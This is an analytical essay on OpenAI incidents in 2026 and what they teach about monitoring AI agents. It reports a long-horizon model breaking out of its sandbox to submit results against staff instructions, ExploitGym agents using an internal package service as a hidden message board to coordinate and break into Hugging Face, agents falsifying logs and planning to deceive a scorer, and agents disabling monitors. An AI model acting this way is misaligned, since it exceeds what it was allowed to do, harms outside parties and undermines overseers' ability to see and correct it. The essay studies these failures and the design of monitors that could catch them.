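OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it, the model kept trying where earlier models had given up. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only to the company's chat system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox,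 the isolated computer it was working in, and then submitted its results publicly.

After several such incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. Its existing controls had mostly checked single actions, but some of the problems came from sequences of actions that each looked acceptable on their own. The new monitor checks the whole trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue.

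One advantage of letting the user make this decision is that they know what the task was and can often recognise a false alarm quickly. But the user also wants the task finished, so for a serious alert it would be safer to involve someone who has nothing to gain from letting the session continue.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. It did not report the number of cases, the detection rate or the rate of false pauses. The replays came from the kind of incident that had prompted the redesign, so they show little about how the monitor handles new problems. Some replays may not have contained the original violation, because a model doesn't behave identically each time.

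The "low severity" label is also somewhat questionable. One of the missed actions was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran, but the attempt seems fairly serious. Ferrando's distinction between attempting an action and carrying it out applies to severity ratings too.

OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, on 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention since the restart. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and was still adjusting them to interrupt people less often.

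### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The same day, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

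The agents were supposed to work separately. But they could all reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, and they used it to leave one another messages and eventually to get onto the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a series of signals that reached its staff:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July outage don't know about the board or grasp its significance |
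| 27 June | A security tool detects an agent scanning the internal network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails under the agents' activity, and monitoring raises an alert | Responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control, take the service offline and rebuild it; tests resume on 7 July |
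| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool flags unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials | Staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |

Three of these signals came before the breach, which took place between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others, but it relies on OpenAI's report, so it isn't independent evidence.

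The alert of 27 June is the most instructive because it was correct and responders found the cause, yet the run continued. A more sensitive monitor wouldn't have changed that. Staff probably treated the alert as what Alahmadi's analysts would call a benign trigger, because scanning a network seemed normal for agents in a hacking test. But these agents had gone beyond the test and were probing the systems that ran it.

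The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it dealt with damaged software more than with the agents' behaviour. Staff closed the flaws they had found, and the rebuild happened to wipe the message board. The agents still had the same tendencies and many of the same impossible tasks. After the tests resumed on 7 July, agents were back on the internet within about a day and had a new message board that afternoon.

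The alert on 19 July came more than eight days after the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems. Agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that activity set off the alert, not the breach at Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the test five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

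Finding everything that had to stop took much longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down. On 29 July they shut down another version they had since identified. A system isn't in safe mode until every gate has confirmed the switch, but this rule is hard to apply in practice because someone first has to know how many gates there are.

### What outside investigators could check

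*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the only detailed outside account among these sources. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 trajectories, along with the messages and files from the main message board. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

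They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents already active there, more than 90% joined in quickly. One agent did much of the early organising and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but others passed work on and new coordinators appeared later. Pausing the most conspicuous agent would therefore probably not have ended the attack. Stopping every agent on the test would have had a much better chance of ending it.

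OpenAI's responders didn't end it either, because they didn't yet know about it. Many of the agents' runs finished at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

The most worrying finding for monitoring is that, in at least 96 trajectories, agents had falsified part of the log so that it showed one tool call when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found cases that were small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. That is hard to reconcile with the altered trajectories, which OpenAI itself supplied, unless the two statements refer to different records. This is another reason to compare agents' logs with records the agents don't control.

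The agents didn't seem to try to falsify their chain of thought, and they often wrote openly in it about their plans to deceive the automated scorer. The trajectories also showed the steps they took to prepare the false entries. A monitor that read the reasoning would have had plenty of evidence of the deception.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model, asked to check the summary, suggested that it might even have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved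 the change.

The attacking agents made a similar mistake. In OpenAI's account, one of them hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. A language-model monitor that accepts approval from the agents it is watching could drop an alert in the same way. Fixed rules avoid this if they accept an approval only from a trusted function, as in Ferrando's incident monitor.

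OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them, and concluded that their data covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. So there is good outside evidence of how many agents took part and how they behaved. But the investigators' remit did not include OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation, its planned remedies or the compromise of its own infrastructure after 13 July.

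### Would the later monitor have paged staff in time?

Before the incident, OpenAI ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring system in place by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

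The timing is plausible. Hugging Face's systems first disclosed secrets to the agents at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the page would have had to arrive by about 04:38 on 10 July. Agents had started the new message board at 16:01 on 8 July, so a monitor would have had about a day and a half of unauthorised communication to detect, much of it accompanied by explicit reasoning about how to cheat.

By then, however, OpenAI knew what to look for. When it reviewed old trajectories, it improved its monitor's recall, the share of violations it catches, for the types of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI doesn't say explicitly whether the deployed system includes those improvements. If it does, the system was tested on the types of behaviour it had already been improved to catch. Even if it doesn't, success on one known incident is weak evidence that the system would catch the next, which OpenAI expects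 may look different.

The claim also lacks a false-alarm rate. A monitor that alerted staff to every run would have passed this test too. False alarms are especially hard to avoid in ExploitGym, because its agents are supposed to write about breaking into software. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of the first message. Suppose 20,000 agents were running, a cautious reading of the "tens of thousands" that Wijk and colleagues mention, and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then have had to sort through about 200 false alerts along with the 50 real ones.

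Paging staff does not stop anything by itself. On 27 June, staff received a correct alert, discovered the message board and let the test continue. OpenAI's claim covers when the monitor would have paged its security team, but not what the team would have done.

A fairer test would use the monitor as it stood before 8 July. Outside researchers could run it on the incident and on ordinary evaluations from the same weeks, then count how often it caught a real problem and how often it paged someone by mistake. Wijk and colleagues had many of the trajectories needed for such a test, but running one wasn't part of their assignment.

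OpenAI makes a similar claim about auto-review, a feature of its coding product in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged.

A decent monitor would probably have noticed something before 11 July, but the evidence that it would have prevented the breach is much weaker. The incident clearly shows that coverage can matter more than accuracy, since a monitor that isn't running misses everything. The 99.9% that OpenAI reported in March was a share of internal coding traffic, so it didn't apply to evaluations like these.

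OpenAI has since extended the requirement for chain-of-thought monitoring to all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of Astra, its next and more capable model, OpenAI requires monitoring whenever the model has tools.

The incident also suggests using a lower alert threshold for agents that have been stuck for a long time on a task nobody has solved, because violations are less rare in that group. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to end up on the board.

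### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

After the incident, OpenAI adopted a rule for its most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages staff at any hour. If staff can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. Under the new rule, staff would have had to show that the alert was false to continue the test, which they couldn't have done because it was true. But staff could make the same decision again if the rule lets them dismiss an accurate alert as false because the behaviour seems normal for a hacking test.

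A separate 30-minute target covers an earlier stage, from when the monitor flags a problem to when security and research staff are notified. Severe alerts may well arrive faster. But if both stages took the full time, an hour in total, the invented company's 50 agents would take about 10,000 actions before the end of it.

An hour would still have made a large difference in July. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come more than two hours before they read the 956 secrets. (That alert came from a different security tool, and staff might not have ranked it among the most severe.)

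The drawback is that work stops unnecessarily whenever staff can't clear a false alert in time. If the monitor raised ten false severe alerts a week and staff cleared eight of them within the half hour, the other two would still stop work. A deadline may also tempt a tired responder to dismiss a night-time alert too quickly, so it would make sense for a colleague to review each dismissal the next day.

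The rule's main weakness is that the agents keep running if nobody answers the page. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end evaluations automatically when staff don't answer. In the longer term, it aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

It was also developing a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, and clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. Both address problems in June and July, when on-call staff first decided against a stop and a later stop took hours.

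### Longer pauses after the incidents

The 30-minute rule applies to a single alert, but OpenAI also stopped whole categories of work for much longer. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model behind the attack and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the security of its research systems.

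The pause on the long-horizon model had ended by then, and limited access was allowed under the new monitor. The other pauses were ending in stages. On 26 August, OpenAI reported that some research was slowly resuming under the new controls and that other work still needed upgrades. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

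Restarting one type of work at a time resembles a half-open circuit breaker in software. Both can reveal only problems that appear at a small scale, but the trouble in July came from hundreds of agents working together.

OpenAI says that the pauses were expensive and delayed its research, but it gives no figure for the cost. Outsiders therefore can't use the earlier calculation to compare the cost of a stop with what it prevents.

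Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that Anthropic has also disclosed several cases in which its most advanced models misbehaved. Such disclosures are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that has better monitors or is more willing to publish will appear to have more incidents.

### When a monitor goes quiet

The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* that OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring during two internal coding tasks in October 2026. OpenAI did not rate either incident among its most severe.

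An OpenAI safety researcher said that the monitors OpenAI's agents disabled belonged to software the agents were editing and weren't the ones watching the agents themselves, according to Arab48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026), a news report in Arabic. If he is right, the headline of The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) is overstated. Even so, the article reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

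OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable, and testing whether models tend to avoid oversight and look for reasons to justify doing so. It has also promised further reviews and stricter safety requirements. It admits it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour. These are all the company's own statements, and outsiders can't tell from them how well the changes work.

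Making a monitor harder to switch off reduces how often it stops reporting. Someone still needs to know when it does, so a gap in its reports has to trigger an alert.

A monitor's silence is more suspicious if it normally raises alerts often. The invented company usually gets ten an hour, so by the Poisson formula the chance of an hour with none is 0.005%, or about one such hour every two and a half years if we count separate hours. An hour of silence at a busy company is therefore a good reason to page someone. When a monitor is better at avoiding false alarms, its alerts are rarer, so silence is weaker evidence that it has stopped working. A monitor that averages one alert a day will be silent for a whole day 37% of the time.

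A monitor that rarely raises alerts therefore needs regular tests with planted violations. In one of the October incidents, the monitor continued to run and record its findings, but its alerts no longer reached the security team. A planted violation would expose this fault only if the test checked that the alert reached the person who should receive it, not just that it appeared in the monitor's own log.

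To catch software that starts without any monitor, the system needs a list of everything running and a list of everything being monitored, and it should raise an alert for any entry that appears only on the first. Planted violations can't catch this problem, because there is no monitor to test. The agents must not be able to edit either list or the program that compares them. Staff will sometimes have to switch a monitor off for maintenance, and each such exception should expire automatically, so that a monitor somebody forgot to switch back on is reported within hours.
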